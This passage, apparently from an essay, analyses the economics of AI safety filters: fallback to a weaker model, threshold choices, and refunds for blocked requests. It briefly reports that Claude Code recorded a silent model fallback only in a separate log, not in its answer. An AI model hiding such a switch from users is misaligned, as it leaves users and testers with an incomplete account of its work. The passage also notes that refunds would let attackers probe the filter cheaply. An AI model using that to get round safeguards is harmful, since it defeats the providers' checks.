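Fallback reduces the harm to users, since an answer from a weaker model is usually better than none. In the outside tests of Fable 5, letting Opus answer the blocked questions restored most of the lost score on graduate-level science. But the switch isn't always obvious. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded it in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had replied.

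Fallback also gives the provider a reason to block more. If it cuts the cost of a wrongful block from $1 to $0.20, and M stays at $10,000, the best threshold falls from 0.01% to 0.002%. That may be acceptable for someone with a simple question, but it is worse for a specialist who needs the stronger model, because the filter will block more of their requests and the weaker model's answers may not be good enough. Anthropic followed this pattern when it launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter and an automatic fallback.

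#### Refunds

Refunds return some of the money customers lose and give the provider a reason to block fewer legitimate requests. A participant in *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* proposed that Google's billing system automatically cancel the charge or restore the user's quota when it detects the marker for a block, so nobody would have to read the request. The idea is practical, since Anthropic used to charge nothing for requests blocked before any output.

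The refund could apply to every block, whether wrongful or correct. Suppose the provider bears $0.10 of the $1 cost of a wrongful block and refunds $0.90 for every block. Its best threshold rises from 0.001% to about 0.01%, the same as if it bore the full $1. This works because very few requests near the threshold are harmful, so the provider would spend very little on refunding attackers.

However, refunds would make it cheaper for attackers to probe the filter. Anthropic gives this reason for charging for some early blocks. A provider could limit refunds per account, but that would hurt researchers whose work the filter blocks every day.

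The refund could also be too small. A short question may cost less than a cent, so refunding it would barely affect the provider's decision about how much to block and wouldn't compensate someone who spent half an hour retyping it. A flat payment for each block would be closer to the user's actual loss, but people could then make money by triggering the filter on purpose.
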